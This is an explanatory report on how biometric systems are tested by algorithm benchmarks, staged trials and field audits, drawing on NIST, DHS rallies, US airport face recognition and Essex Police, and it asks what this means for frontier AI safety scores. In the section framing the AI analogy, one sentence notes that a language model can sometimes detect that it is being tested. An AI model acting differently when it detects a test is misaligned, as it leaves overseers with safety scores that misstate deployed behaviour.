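# From benchmark scores to deployment outcomes: can the three kinds of biometric test be used for frontier AI safety?

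## Three ways to test a biometric system

Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time, often publish safety scores when they release a new model. A typical score is the share of harmful requests in a fixed list that the model refuses. But people use the model as part of a product, which also includes instructions, filters, tools, an interface and often a person who acts on the answer. If the model has a good safety score, what can anyone infer about the product in use?

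Engineers who test biometric systems have worked on a similar question since the 1990s. Biometrics is the automated recognition of people from characteristics such as faces, fingerprints and voices. A face recognition algorithm may make almost no mistakes on stored photographs and still do badly at a door where the light is poor and people look at their phones. In 1999 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, divided biometric tests into three types, according to *Fundamental issues in biometric performance testing* (Wayman, Possolo and Mansfield, 2010). *An Introduction to Evaluating Biometric Systems* (Phillips, Martin and colleagues, 2000), by four NIST researchers, describes the three types and calls them technology, scenario and operational evaluation.

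### The algorithm, the staged system and the working site

A technology evaluation tests the algorithm alone. The tester collects a database of faces, fingerprints or voices, gives developers part of it to tune their software on, and withholds the rest. Every entrant's algorithm then runs on the same withheld samples. Phillips and colleagues said the purpose of such tests was to measure the state of the art, track progress and identify promising approaches. They insisted on unseen data because a test on familiar data measures only how well a developer can tune a system to one data set. They also wanted the test to be moderately difficult, because if every entrant scores near 100%, nobody can tell them apart.

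A scenario evaluation tests a complete system, including its sensor, in a staged setting that models a class of applications. One example is a face recognition system that checks the identity of people entering a secure room. The purpose is to find out whether the technology is mature enough for such uses. The tester can keep the room, the volunteers and the task the same for every system, but not the data, because each system has its own camera or scanner and so receives slightly different images of the same people.

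An operational evaluation tests one system at one site, for example whether system X meets building Y's requirements when it verifies people entering the building. The tester controls very little, and the test subjects are whoever turns up.

Only the technology test can be repeated exactly. A stored photograph is the same file every time a program reads it, but a volunteer who returns to a camera stands a little differently and may have learned where to look. Phillips and colleagues therefore wrote that scenario tests cannot be repeated, only retried under similar conditions. They described operational tests only as similar to scenario tests. The current international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), is less strict. It classes technology results as repeatable, scenario results as "quasi-repeatable" if the tester controls the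 setting and the population, and operational results as not repeatable.

A second difference, at least as important, is whether testers have ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of the right answer. In a staged test, the experimenter knows who each volunteer is and can ask one to claim another's identity. At a working site, an impostor whom the system admits looks in the log like any other successful entry. Operators can count how many people the system turned away, but without a further check they cannot tell how many of those refusals were mistakes. Stored data can also be mislabelled. Wayman and colleagues cite a NIST estimate that about one label in a thousand in government databases is wrong, and in one evaluation NIST declined to report error rates below that level.

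### Error rates and the threshold

Most numbers in biometrics measure performance on one of two tasks. In verification, a person claims an identity and the system accepts or rejects the claim. In identification, the system searches a database for a match to an unknown person.

A verification system compares two samples, produces a similarity score, and declares a match if the score is above a threshold. It can make two kinds of error. A false match is a declared match between samples from different people, and a false non-match is a failure to match two samples from the same person. Phillips and colleagues used the older terms false alarm and false reject. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches, and lowering it does the reverse. Either error rate therefore means little without the other, since a system that rejects everyone has no false matches. A bank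 will probably set a cash machine's threshold low to avoid irritating customers, while the operator of a secure area will set it high.

NIST tested speaker recognition systems on recorded telephone conversations from several hundred speakers, and the results illustrate the trade-off. The entries are the percentages of genuine speakers whom the systems wrongly rejected.

| False alarms allowed | Same phone number, presumably same handset | Different number, same type of handset | Different number, different type of handset |
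|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 7% | 25% |
| 5% | 2% | 11% | 38% |
| 1% | 7% | 21% | 63% |

The table shows the effect of the threshold down each column and the effect of the telephone across each row. The telephone's effect is just as large. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, changing to a different type of handset raised false rejects from 7% to 63%, although the handset is not part of the recognition algorithm.

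Face recognition showed much the same pattern. NIST researchers ran the FERET evaluation between September 1996 and March 1997 on a database of 1,196 people. Phillips and colleagues report results for the best algorithm in each category at a false-alarm rate of 2%. The share of genuine pairs wrongly rejected was 0.4% when both photographs were taken on the same day in the same lighting, 9% when they were taken on the same day in different lighting, 11% when they were taken on different days, and 43% when they were taken more than a year and a half apart.

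All of these figures come from technology evaluations. A good test on stored data exposes such problems and separates them more cleanly than any live test could. However, it cannot show the mix of users at a particular door. Calculating the error rate there also requires knowing how many users enrolled last week and how many enrolled two years ago. If half the users resembled the 0.4% category and half the 43% category, the overall rate would be about 22%, which is not among the reported results.

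Wayman and colleagues extend this argument with a later NIST fingerprint test of four software packages on four databases. At a false match rate of one in 10,000, one package correctly accepted between 98.45% and 99.55% of genuine pairs, depending on the database. That is a difference of about one percentage point, but the error rate more than tripled, from 0.45% to 1.55%. Switching from one of the databases to another improved one package's results and worsened a competitor's. They conclude that each result applies only to a specific combination of software and database, and that averaging the results into "the accuracy" of the software would be scientifically wrong.

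For identification against a watchlist, the corresponding rates are the true positive identification rate (TPIR) and the false positive identification rate (FPIR). TPIR is the share of passes by people on the list in which the system returns the right identity. FPIR is the share of passes by people not on the list that raise an alert. The two rates have different denominators. Suppose 10,000 people walk past a camera and 10 of them are on the list. With a TPIR of 90% and an FPIR of 0.1%, the system raises 9 correct alerts and about 10 false ones, so more than half its alerts are wrong. Both rates also depend on the threshold and the size of the list, which ISO/IEC requires testers to declare.

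### When the algorithm gets no image

The matching algorithm is only one part of the pipeline, engineers' term for everything between the input and the outcome, including capture, thresholds and the people who operate the system. The system needs a usable sample before it can make a comparison, and sometimes it does not get one, for example because the finger is too dry, the person has turned away, or the image falls below the system's quality limit. The failure-to-acquire rate is the share of attempts that fail in this way.

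ISO/IEC has a strict accounting rule for these cases. Testers leave them out of the false match and false non-match rates, which describe the comparison algorithm, and include them in the false reject rate, which describes the system. If a user gets a single attempt, then

false reject rate = failure to acquire + false non-match × (1 − failure to acquire).

A hypothetical system gets no usable image from 5% of attempts by genuine users, and its matcher wrongly rejects 1% of the rest. Of 10,000 genuine attempts, 500 never reach the matcher, and the matcher rejects 95 of the other 9,500. In total, 595 attempts (5.95%) fail, although the matcher is right about 99% of the genuine pairs it compares. More than four-fifths of the failures happen before the matcher runs.

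The sum has an awkward consequence. A stricter quality limit removes the difficult images, so the matcher's own error rates fall while failures to acquire rise. Imagine that the operator of this system raises the limit until the scanner discards 10% of attempts and the matcher wrongly rejects only 0.5% of the remainder. The matcher's score has improved from 99% to 99.5%. The share of genuine users who fail has gone from 5.95% to 10.45%. Anyone who saw only the model-level score, meaning the result for the algorithm without the rest of the pipeline, would think the system had got better. (For impostors it has, slightly, since an attempt that yields no image cannot produce a false match either.)

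Real systems usually allow more than one attempt, which lowers the failure rate, but testers cannot calculate by how much from the single-attempt rate because attempts are not independent. Somebody whose fingerprints are hard to read at the first attempt will probably have trouble at the third. If attempts were independent, allowing three would reduce a failure rate of 5.95% to about 0.02%. ISO/IEC warns that estimates that assume independence can be quite inaccurate, and requires testers to measure the multi-attempt rate directly.

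A small trial in the 2000 article shows how large the capture problem can be. The NIST researchers set up 40 computer accounts, each tied to a different finger, using all ten fingers of four people. They then tested every finger against every account, making 1,600 attempts, of which the system should have accepted 40. False alarms ranged from zero to 0.4%, false rejects from zero to 44%, and the share of scans that failed the quality check from 0.5% to 37%. The person with the fewest bad scans also had the fewest false rejects, and the person with the most had the most. The trial shows that the same scanner and software can work well for one person and badly for another, though four people are far too few to estimate a rate for any population.

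A technology evaluation will tend to miss all this, because the samples already exist when the test begins. The collector may even have removed the worst of them. The part of the standard on laboratory tests (ISO/IEC, 2007) has a separate term, the failure at source rate, for samples discarded before the evaluation, such as photographs with no face in them. However, stored samples let a tester measure rare errors with far fewer people than a live test would need. To estimate a false match rate of 0.1% to within about 30% either way, a tester needs some 30 errors and therefore about 30,000 comparisons between different people. If no one could take part twice, that would require 60,000 volunteers. With stored samples, the tester can compare everyone with everyone else, so 1,000 people yield 499,500 pairs. These pairs are not fully independent, so the statistical confidence is lower than the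 count suggests, but there is often no other practical way to measure rare errors.

### How the standards divide the work

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) soon adopted NIST's three types of test in their 19795 series of standards. Part 1 defines all three types and the error rates. Its second edition dates from 2021, and ISO/IEC marked it for revision in September 2025. Part 2, published in 2007, covers both technology and scenario evaluation. Part 6, published in 2012, covers operational evaluation, and ISO/IEC confirmed it without revision in September 2024.

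The order in which the parts appeared reflected how much experience testers had with each kind of test. ISO/IEC noted in 2007 that the large majority of biometric tests were technology or scenario evaluations. The US National Research Council's *Biometric Recognition* (2010), a review of the whole field, found that the guidelines for operational testing were still unfinished and that the community had little experience with such tests and few published methods or results to build on. The review also concluded that standardised evaluations may not reliably predict performance in the field. Finding out how a working system performs ultimately requires an operational test, it argued, because modelling every relevant human and technical factor in a laboratory is so hard.

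Two cases in the National Research Council review give that view some support. In the late 1990s the US Army developed a rugged laptop kit for recording the faces, fingerprints and irises of people whom soldiers encountered. Demand in Iraq and Afghanistan was urgent, and the Army deployed hundreds of devices without the usual acceptance tests. The FBI could not use the fingerprints, because the designers had not planned for sending them to the FBI's system. A perfect score for the matching algorithm would not have prevented this failure, which emerged only after the devices were in use.

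Operational testing worked better for the FBI's own fingerprint system. The bureau deployed the system in 1999, tracked its routine searches for five years, and found that human examiners had confirmed every candidate above a certain similarity score. It then let the system declare matches above that score without an examiner, which covered about a quarter of the hits that had previously needed one. The examiners' judgments provided ground truth, which operational tests usually lack, but only for the candidates the system returned, so the test could not measure how many people the search had missed.

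Different sources use these terms differently. The same review describes how Walt Disney World chose biometric equipment for its park entrances. Disney's "scenario testing" took place in the live environment with real visitors, which would be much closer to an operational evaluation under the ISO/IEC definitions. Its "technology testing" meant exposing a device to extreme conditions, such as very bright light, to see where it failed. In this report, the terms have the meanings that Phillips and colleagues gave them.

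Two features of the standards matter to anyone adapting them for another field. ISO/IEC discourages single-number summaries of accuracy and asks that any overall figure be based on the application, including the consequences of each kind of error. The standard also excludes people who deliberately try to defeat the system, as does the part on operational tests. The error rates above therefore describe ordinary users and accidental resemblance. Separate security tests cover attacks, such as the use of a forged fingerprint.

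### A first guess for AI

For AI models, the technology evaluation would be a benchmark, which is a fixed set of prompts with an agreed way of grading the answers. The scenario evaluation would be a staged trial, in which volunteers use a complete product or an AI agent works in a simulated environment. The operational evaluation would measure a deployed product, with real users and real consequences. The model takes the place of the matcher, and a user who never gives the model the facts it needs is somewhat like a finger that leaves no readable print.

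This hypothesis could be wrong. If it is right, the parts of the pipeline that the benchmark left out should usually explain the gap between a model's score and the product's failure rate, as they did for the gap between 1% and 5.95%. The hypothesis would be less useful if the model itself changed between the test and the site. This may happen with a language model because, unlike a fingerprint, it can sometimes detect that it is being tested.

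## Face recognition at US airports, from algorithm tests to boarding gates

Face recognition at US departure gates has gone through all three kinds of test. Congress wants a biometric record of foreign visitors leaving the country, partly to show who has overstayed a visa. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the border agency of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), creates this record by comparing a photograph of each boarding passenger with a gallery, a set of stored pictures of the people expected on the flight. NIST has tested face recognition algorithms on stored images, DHS has tested cameras and algorithms together at a staged checkpoint, and auditors have examined the system in use at boarding gates.

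### NIST's algorithm tests

NIST runs an ongoing technology evaluation called the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, formerly the Face Recognition Vendor Test. Developers submit software, and NIST runs every entry on the same images, which it does not release. The main collection in NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018) contained 26.6 million portrait photographs of 12.3 million people.

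The best algorithms now score as high as 99.95%. Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025) cite this figure in *Why We Shouldn’t Trust Facial Recognition’s Glowing Test Scores* to dispute what people infer from it. Scores are still rising. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a vendor, announced in August that it ranked first on searches of a gallery of 12 million people. It also reported more than 40% fewer errors in the visa and border test than its 2025 entry.

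Galleries of that size are a severe test because every extra face is another chance of a false match. If an algorithm searches by comparing the new photograph with each of N stored ones, and the false match rate for a single comparison is FMR, then

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N, or roughly N × FMR when that product is small.

Take an algorithm that wrongly matches one pair in a million. With 420 people in the gallery, roughly a planeload, someone who is not among them has a 0.04% chance of a false match. With 12 million people in the gallery, a false match is almost certain. The operator of the larger system has to raise the threshold a long way, and the test shows how many genuine matches the algorithm then loses. (Some algorithms adjust their scores to the size of the gallery and do not follow the formula.)

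At this level of accuracy, mistakes in the test data start to matter. NIST (2021) removed images that did not belong in its mugshot sets, including profile views, tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs on the wall behind the subject. Removing them lowered every algorithm's miss rate.

Large collections also let NIST compare rare errors between groups of people. In December 2019 it published a study that found large demographic differences in false matches, which varied a great deal between algorithms. NIST (2019) reported that in one-to-many searches of 1.6 million FBI mugshots, the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate. For one-to-one matching, NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page keeps a running table of how both kinds of error vary with age, sex and race, last updated in March 2025. NIST updated its guide to the one-to-many results, *Context and Explanation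 of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), in December 2025.

A test with live volunteers would probably have missed these differences. Suppose an algorithm falsely matches one pair in a million in one group and one pair in 100,000 in another. A tester who recruits 182 people from each group and compares everyone within a group gets 16,471 pairs per group. The expected number of false matches is 0.016 in the first group and 0.16 in the second, so the tester would most likely see none in either group and miss the tenfold difference. If the tester instead compared stored photographs of 100,000 people from each group in the same way, the expected numbers would be about 5,000 and 50,000.

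### What the scores leave open

Canmetin and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute accept that NIST's benchmark is invaluable for tracking progress, but they object to using it to justify deployment, above all by the police. They point out that most of the test images are far cleaner than surveillance footage, and that only 14% are service-desk webcam images, which NIST added to represent less controlled conditions. They also argue that the galleries are small compared with those of systems that search hundreds of millions of faces, and that the test data may not represent the people a deployed system will scan.

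The point about galleries matters little at an airport gate, where the system searches a few hundred faces, but the point about image quality applies everywhere. NIST had made much the same argument four years earlier. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7*, Grother, Hom and colleagues (2021) used stored images to simulate aircraft boarding, and wrote that their results did not show how well any particular airport system works.

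The researchers simulated 567 flights, each with a gallery of 420 people who held travel documents from the same part of the world. The gallery pictures came from airport arrivals halls. They searched the galleries with 132,931 photographs of departing travellers, most of them taken at airports. They set each threshold so that about one in 3,333 searches for a person outside the gallery would produce a match. For five of the 29 algorithms, the table gives the percentage of travellers each one failed to match.

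| Algorithm | Submitted | 420 people, all earlier photos | 420 people, one photo each | 42,000 people, one photo each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC-0 | June 2018 | 15.41% | 18.85% | 91.97% |
| NEC-3 | October 2018 | 0.99% | 1.29% | 1.78% |
| IDEMIA-4 | June 2018 | 4.96% | 8.13% | 17.81% |
| IDEMIA-8 | March 2021 | 0.02% | 0.15% | 0.49% |
| VisionLabs-10 | February 2021 | 0.02% | 0.13% | 0.61% |

Accuracy varied greatly between algorithms, even between versions from one company. NEC's October entry missed about a fifteenth as many travellers as its June entry. A buyer who knows only that a system "uses NEC" or "uses IDEMIA" therefore knows very little about its accuracy. In slides with data up to 2026, Grother shows that the gains have lasted and warns about the risk of continuing to use an old algorithm.

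The ranking of algorithms also depended on the images. NEC-2 and NEC-3 had been the most accurate algorithms on large mugshot searches in 2018 and were still in the top five in 2021. On the poorer airport images, a Microsoft algorithm from 2018 did better than either. Even a buyer who wants only a ranking therefore needs one based on images similar to those the system will process.

Grother and colleagues listed reasons why an airport's results might be better or worse than theirs. They had no passport or visa photographs, which are better than pictures from arrivals halls, so a real system might do better. NIST also had only prototypes, and could not confirm that anyone had deployed them. Airline staff had sometimes sent very tall or short travellers, and those with children, to the ordinary queue. If the collection contained few such people, the simulation overestimated how well a real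 system would do.

Their error rate also measured the share of searches that failed, while an operator wants to know the share of travellers the system failed to match, including those who never stood in front of a working camera. They wrote that an airline needs a laboratory test of cameras to choose one, but has to observe boarding at the gate to learn how many passengers end up with a gate agent.

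Grother saw several such problems on visits to airports in June 2019. Some cameras did not trigger until the passenger had stepped away and come back. Others photographed airline staff near the gate, and the system matched the staff to passengers. Sometimes the system mistook one passenger for another, which could cause trouble when the second passenger reached the camera, because the system had already recorded them as boarded.

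### Cameras, volunteers and a time limit

In March 2018 the DHS Science and Technology Directorate held its first Biometric Technology Rally, a staged test focused on the camera, at the Maryland Test Facility. Matching algorithms had improved, but many systems still failed to obtain an image quickly, according to HSToday, and a slow system holds up the queue at a checkpoint. Staff built a standard security checkpoint and sent volunteers through it under a realistic time limit. Biometric Update's *DHS ‘very pleased’ with Biometric Technology Rally, results will drive future R&D* reports 364 volunteers and 4,368 assessments of individual systems, or 12 per volunteer.

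The first rally concentrated on acquisition systems, the cameras and software that capture the image. In a paper on the results, Howard (2018) called for a renewed focus on failure to acquire in fast, unattended systems. NIST's tests leave out image acquisition.

The second rally, in May 2019, combined cameras and matchers from different companies. It included 14 acquisition systems and 15 matching algorithms for face, iris and fingerprint recognition, and the goal was to process each person in under ten seconds. This design lets testers run several matchers on pictures from one camera, and one matcher on pictures from several cameras. If every matcher fails on the same picture, the problem is probably the camera, but if only one fails, the problem is probably that matcher.

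Biometric Update's *DHS S&T Biometric Technology Rally results suggest face best for fast processing* reports that four matchers identified every volunteer when they used images from one particular acquisition system. Most pairings did much worse. The target was to identify 99% of volunteers, and a contractor working on the rally said in a webinar, reported by Defense Daily, that a buyer who combined a camera and a matcher without testing them together might have about a 12% chance of success. An excellent matcher may therefore perform poorly with the wrong camera, and a test of the matcher alone does not show which cameras to avoid.

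In 2020 the organisers added face masks and tested six cameras and 13 matchers with 582 volunteers, who walked up one at a time in a rough imitation of an airport. With masks on, the best combination of camera and matcher identified 96% of people and the median combination about 77%, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition up to 96 percent accurate with masks*. The best result shows what the technology can do, but a buyer of an ordinary system should probably expect something nearer the median.

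The 2022 rally was harder because the cameras had to photograph consenting people in small groups while leaving out bystanders and people who had declined. SecurityInfoWatch's *DHS announces results of 2022 Biometric Technology Rally* describes 11 days of testing with 575 volunteers and 40 combinations of four cameras and ten matchers. DHS had chosen six camera systems. One vendor withdrew before installation and another during setup, Defense Daily reported. No error rate includes those two withdrawals, although a camera that never becomes operational is also a failure for a buyer. On average, the remaining systems photographed fewer than 1% of the people they were supposed to ignore.

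A rally includes the camera but is less statistically precise than NIST's simulation, which could distinguish failure rates of 0.02% and 0.15%. Even if a system makes no mistakes with 575 people at a rally, its true failure rate could be as high as about 0.5%, at the 95% confidence level. The volunteers also weren't catching a flight, and no airline employee was trying to get them on board.

### Identity checks on people's own phones

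Remote identity checks, in which someone photographs a driving licence and then takes a selfie, raise the same problem. DHS has tested separately how well these systems check the document, match the face to it, and detect whether a live person is present. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the government's sign-in service Login.gov, wanted to know how complete products perform when the public uses them.

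*A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 3,991 people whom GSA recruited across the country between August 2023 and April 2024. Each participant tried five commercial products in random order, using a phone to photograph an identity document and take a selfie for each. The products rejected 10.5%, 14.3%, 14.6%, 15.8% and 53.1% of genuine users. Three of the five used face-matching algorithms that NIST had tested.

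These error rates are far higher than any that a leading algorithm gets on stored photographs, but they measure the complete product. A rejection could come from the photograph, the document check, the face match or the test for a live person. When the results came out, GSA had not yet analysed which step caused the most false rejections, but planned to. The figures therefore show that complete products fail often, but not how much the face match contributes.

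Participants did not learn whether a product had accepted them, so they could not try again after a rejection, as a real applicant might. This raises the measured rejection rates. Leaving out people who gave up partway through, some of them for technical reasons, lowers the rates, because at least some of those people would probably have failed in real life. The study also included no impostors, so a low rejection rate could simply mean that a product is lenient.

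The demographic results also need care because the margins used to judge equity were wide. The researchers set a margin around each product's overall rejection rate by repeatedly resampling the data, and called the product inequitable if any group's rate fell outside it. One product rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than its margin allowed, and another rejected Asian American and Pacific Islander participants less often. The product that rejected 14.3% of people overall had a margin of 7.9 percentage points, so it could have rejected 22% of one group and still counted as equitable.

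Fatima and colleagues call their work a scenario evaluation, which is fair, since nobody's benefits depended on the outcome. It is closer to real use than a rally because the study did not control the lighting, the phones or the users' skill with a camera. DHS's tests of separate parts make it easier to find a weak component, but they cannot show how the errors add up when a person has to get through every step.

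### The airport pilot

Between 2013 and 2016, CBP tested face, iris and fingerprint recognition in the laboratory and in small field trials, and chose face recognition after a trial in Atlanta. In 2017 it expanded the trial to nine airports and about ten flights a day. Before each flight, the system used the passenger list to build a gallery of passport, visa and border photographs. At the gate, a camera photographed each passenger and sent the picture over a wireless network to CBP's matching service. A green screen meant a match, yellow meant a poor photograph, and blue meant no match. If the screen was blue, an officer checked the passenger.

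The department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) audited the pilot. DHS OIG's *Progress Made, but CBP Faces Challenges Implementing a Biometric Capability* (2018) contains two success rates for August to December 2017, averaging 98% and 85%. The higher one, the technical match rate, covers only passengers who had both a photograph from the gate and a photograph in the gallery. The lower one is the share of all passengers in the pilot whose identity the system confirmed. (Both leave out children under 14 and people over 79, whom the programme did not cover.)

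| 2017 | Technical match rate | Passengers not photographed | Passengers confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | 98.6% | not given | 87.3% |
| September | 99.3% | 5% | 86.5% |
| October | 98.9% | 14% | 83.8% |
| November | 97.3% | not given | 84.2% |
| December | 98.1% | 15% | 82.7% |

In December, cameras photographed 85% of passengers, CBP had a stored picture for about 99%, and the algorithm matched 98.1% of those with both. Multiplying these rates gives 82.6% of passengers confirmed, close to the reported 82.7%. Of the roughly 17 in every 100 passengers the system did not confirm, 15 had not been photographed, and fewer than two were passengers the algorithm failed to match. The same calculation gives 84.2% for October, compared with a reported 83.8%. For September it gives 93%, about seven points above the reported figure, and the audit does not explain the difference.

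So in at least two of the three months that anyone can check, failure to acquire accounted for most of the gap. It had several causes, none of which was a weakness in the matching algorithm.

The most obvious problem was the wireless network. At eight of the nine airports, CBP relied on wireless signals that typically weakened when many passengers went online, so cameras lost their connection and staff had to restart them. At Washington's Dulles airport, the auditors watched one camera restart five times during boarding for a single flight, while more than 40 passengers got on without a check. Dulles failed to photograph 33% of passengers in October. In December, poor connections kept CBP from processing 13 flights at all.

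Staffing was another problem. CBP officers had to set up, run and put away the cameras and deal with passengers the system did not match, on top of their usual enforcement work, which took priority. They could not process 10 flights in November and 18 in December.

CBP also allowed airlines to skip the photographs when an incoming aircraft arrived late and left less time to board the next flight. The auditors saw an airline in Atlanta do this to avoid a delay, and about 120 passengers boarded unchecked. Between January and November, more than 220 flights left with fewer than three-quarters of their passengers confirmed. The auditors worried that skipping the check would become a habit.

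The stored photographs caused a smaller loss, which did lower the technical match rate. People under 29 were 18% of passengers but 36% of those who failed to match, and people over 70 were 4% of passengers but 10% of the failures. CBP blamed this partly on old photographs, whose effect the FERET evaluation had measured in the 1990s. US citizens were up to six times as likely as foreigners to be rejected, largely because the government held fewer photographs of them.

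Two other results had the same weakness as the 98%. They came from tests that covered only the component CBP had built, and so missed delays or failures beyond it. CBP reported that its system took less than a second to match a passenger, but the auditors found that the whole process, from taking the photograph to the officer receiving an answer, took six seconds on average. A separate test showed that the matching service could handle 1,169 flights a day, but did not simulate the exchange of data with the other government systems it depended on.

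A rally could have caught some of these problems, such as cameras that were slow to respond. It would have been much less likely to catch an airline's decision to put punctuality first, because airlines don't operate the staged checkpoint.

### What later audits found

By early 2019, CBP had face recognition in 15 airports and DHS was still reporting an average match rate of 98%, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric exit expected to process nearly all air passengers departing U.S.* An independent test team within CBP then ran a formal operational evaluation in May and June 2019. The results are in *Facial Recognition* (2020), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

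The system correctly matched 98% of the travellers it photographed, against a requirement of 90%, and wrongly matched 0.0092%, against a limit of 0.1%. But it photographed only about 80% of the travellers it was meant to cover, short of the required 97%. If the two rates can be multiplied, it confirmed the identities of about 78% of those travellers, a lower share than in any month of the 2017 audit. Travellers went unphotographed for familiar reasons: cameras broke down, staff had set some systems up wrongly, and airline agents sent families and people in wheelchairs around the cameras to save time.

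NIST's later simulation was quite close to the airport result for the part of the system it covered. NEC supplied the airport system's matching technology, and NEC-3 identified 98.7% or 99% of travellers in the simulation, depending on the number of stored photographs, compared with 98% at the airport. The agreement may be partly luck, since the galleries differed and NIST did not know which version CBP used. Still, it suggests that a good technology evaluation can predict how well the matcher will do on the images it receives. As a forecast for the whole system, 99% would have been about 20 points too high.

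Average match rates could also hide failures at individual gates. GAO staff watched five flights in 2019, and on one of them the system failed to match about a quarter of the travellers, even after repeated attempts. CBP learned of the problem from GAO, traced it to the cameras and lighting at that terminal, and found similar trouble on other flights there. CBP's own monitoring covered only two random flights per airport each week, so a fault at one terminal could have gone unnoticed for weeks. It had decided against closer monitoring partly because the system matched such a high share of the photographs it did capture. By 2021 CBP had added automatic performance reports, which included the share of international departures that used the system.

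GAO also recommended a plan to reach the 97% photography target. CBP agreed at first, then dropped the target. Airlines took part voluntarily, and GAO noted in 2022 that CBP did not have enough staff to monitor every gate. DHS approved the new requirements in November 2022 with no minimum photograph rate, and GAO closed its recommendation as not implemented. CBP's decision was defensible, because it would be unfair to hold the system to a standard that depended on airlines CBP did not control. However, the photograph rate had also revealed the gap between the algorithm's test results and the system's performance at the gate.

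Even with a perfect photograph rate, judging whether the programme was useful would have required an outcome measure, meaning a measure of what happened because people used the system. The 2017 pilot confirmed 105,000 departures by foreign visitors, about 1,300 of whom had overstayed. But DHS's director of test and evaluation reviewed the 2019 results and found no clear, measurable benefit to CBP's existing work at airports. Officers were generally not at the gates, and the alerts they received about failed matches contained nothing they could act on.

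Normally that finding would have led to a rating of "not operationally effective". But the director saw some value in more reliable departure records, which might help the government trace people who overstay, and created a new category for the system, "potential to be operationally effective". DHS approved the system for full deployment in December 2019.

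## One face recognition system tested three ways by Essex Police

The airport tests involved different algorithms, cameras and years, so comparing them takes some guesswork. A closer comparison is possible for the live facial recognition software from the Israeli company Corsight that Essex Police, in the east of England, has used since August 2024. Cameras on a police van film a street, and the software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police want to find. If the similarity score reaches a threshold, an operator sees both pictures and decides whether officers should approach the person. A laboratory has tested the software on recorded video, university researchers have tested it with actors on an Essex street, and the force keeps a log of its use.

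### What the supplier offered

Before the force bought the software, it asked for independent tests of bias, and Corsight supplied 2022 results from NIST and DHS. Detective Superintendent Stephen Jennings, who authorises the deployments, reports both sets of results in the force's equality assessment (Jennings (2026), *Equality impact assessment*).

The NIST figures are false match rates for single comparisons, at a threshold where the rate for white men was 1 in 1,000. The rate was 1 in 2,000 for white women and about 1 in 909 for Black women. The force called this the smallest gap of any algorithm submitted, but Computer Weekly found no public NIST data to support this. No police force could use that threshold on a street, because with 2,000 people on the watchlist, a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 would give every passer-by an 86% chance of a false match. The comparison between groups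 may not hold at the much stricter threshold that a street requires.

The DHS figure was a matching rate of 99.8% at the 2022 rally. Unlike the volunteers there, people in a shopping street have no reason to face the camera.

The force ran its own acceptance test in July 2024, with police officers as subjects, and recorded no false alerts at a threshold of 45. It chose a safer threshold of 55 for deployments. The threshold promised in an earlier assessment was "0.6 or above", but that number came from a test of NEC's algorithm, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. Different algorithms score similarity on different scales, so a safe threshold for one can't be used to set the threshold for another.

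### Replaying London video

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, published *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* in March 2026. The evaluation uses video that the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, recorded in the summer of 2022. During four deployments in London and one in Cardiff, 401 actors, extras and police cadets walked past the cameras among the public. Most did so ten times, and there were 3,988 passes in all. Staff scanned a barcode on each participant's badge at every pass, so NPL knew who had passed and when.

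NPL ran the video through Apollo 4, the version of Corsight's software it was testing, with a watchlist of about 180,000 police custody photographs. It added the participants' photographs to the watchlist to measure how often the software recognised them, then removed those photographs to measure false alerts.

| Threshold | TPIR | False alerts | FPIR, 180,000 images | FPIR expected for 18,000 | FPIR expected for 1,800 |
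|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 | 1.20% | 1 in 830 | 1 in 8,300 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 | 0.52% | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 19,000 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 | 0.17% | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 57,000 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 | 0.05% | 1 in 20,000 | under 1 in 100,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0 | 0.00% | under 1 in 20,000 | under 1 in 100,000 |

NPL called this a technology evaluation, which is right under the ISO/IEC definitions because the input is a fixed recording that NEC's software had already run on. But it is much closer to police work than a test on portraits, because the recording shows the lighting and crowds of a real street.

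NPL calculated the last two columns by scaling the false alerts down in proportion to the size of the watchlist. The figure of 1 in 57,000 is therefore based on seven false alerts from only three people, one of whom probably accounts for five. Only one Black woman had a false alert at threshold 55, yet the average rate for the 60 Black women in the test was 0.83%, so the software must have misidentified her on about half of her walks. NPL gives a standard error of 0.13 percentage points on a rate of 0.17%, so the true figure for a list of 1,800 could be close to zero or as high as about 1 in 23,000.

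### Actors on a street in Chelmsford

In February 2025, more than a year before NPL published, Cambridge researchers Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey tested the system in Essex. They sent 188 actors past the force's vans in Chelmsford during a live deployment, as Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. *Live Facial Recognition: Accuracy, Watchlists, and Deterrence*, which Essex Police released in March 2026, reports that the system correctly identified 50.7% of those on the watchlist at the operational threshold of 55.

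This was a scenario evaluation carried out during a real police operation. The street, vans and weather were typical of ordinary police work, and only the wanted people were staged. The researchers had ground truth, so they could count the people the system missed.

### Why 89% became 51%

At the same threshold, the software missed about one person in nine in NPL's test and about one in two in Chelmsford. Jennings's summary of the NPL results includes the 89%, but the summary of the Cambridge results leaves out the overall rate. According to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025), an independent committee that advises public bodies in Essex suggested that the force bring the two teams together to explain why their results differed. The only explanation in Essex Police's later account of both studies, *Live Facial Recognition*, is that environmental conditions affected performance in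 both.

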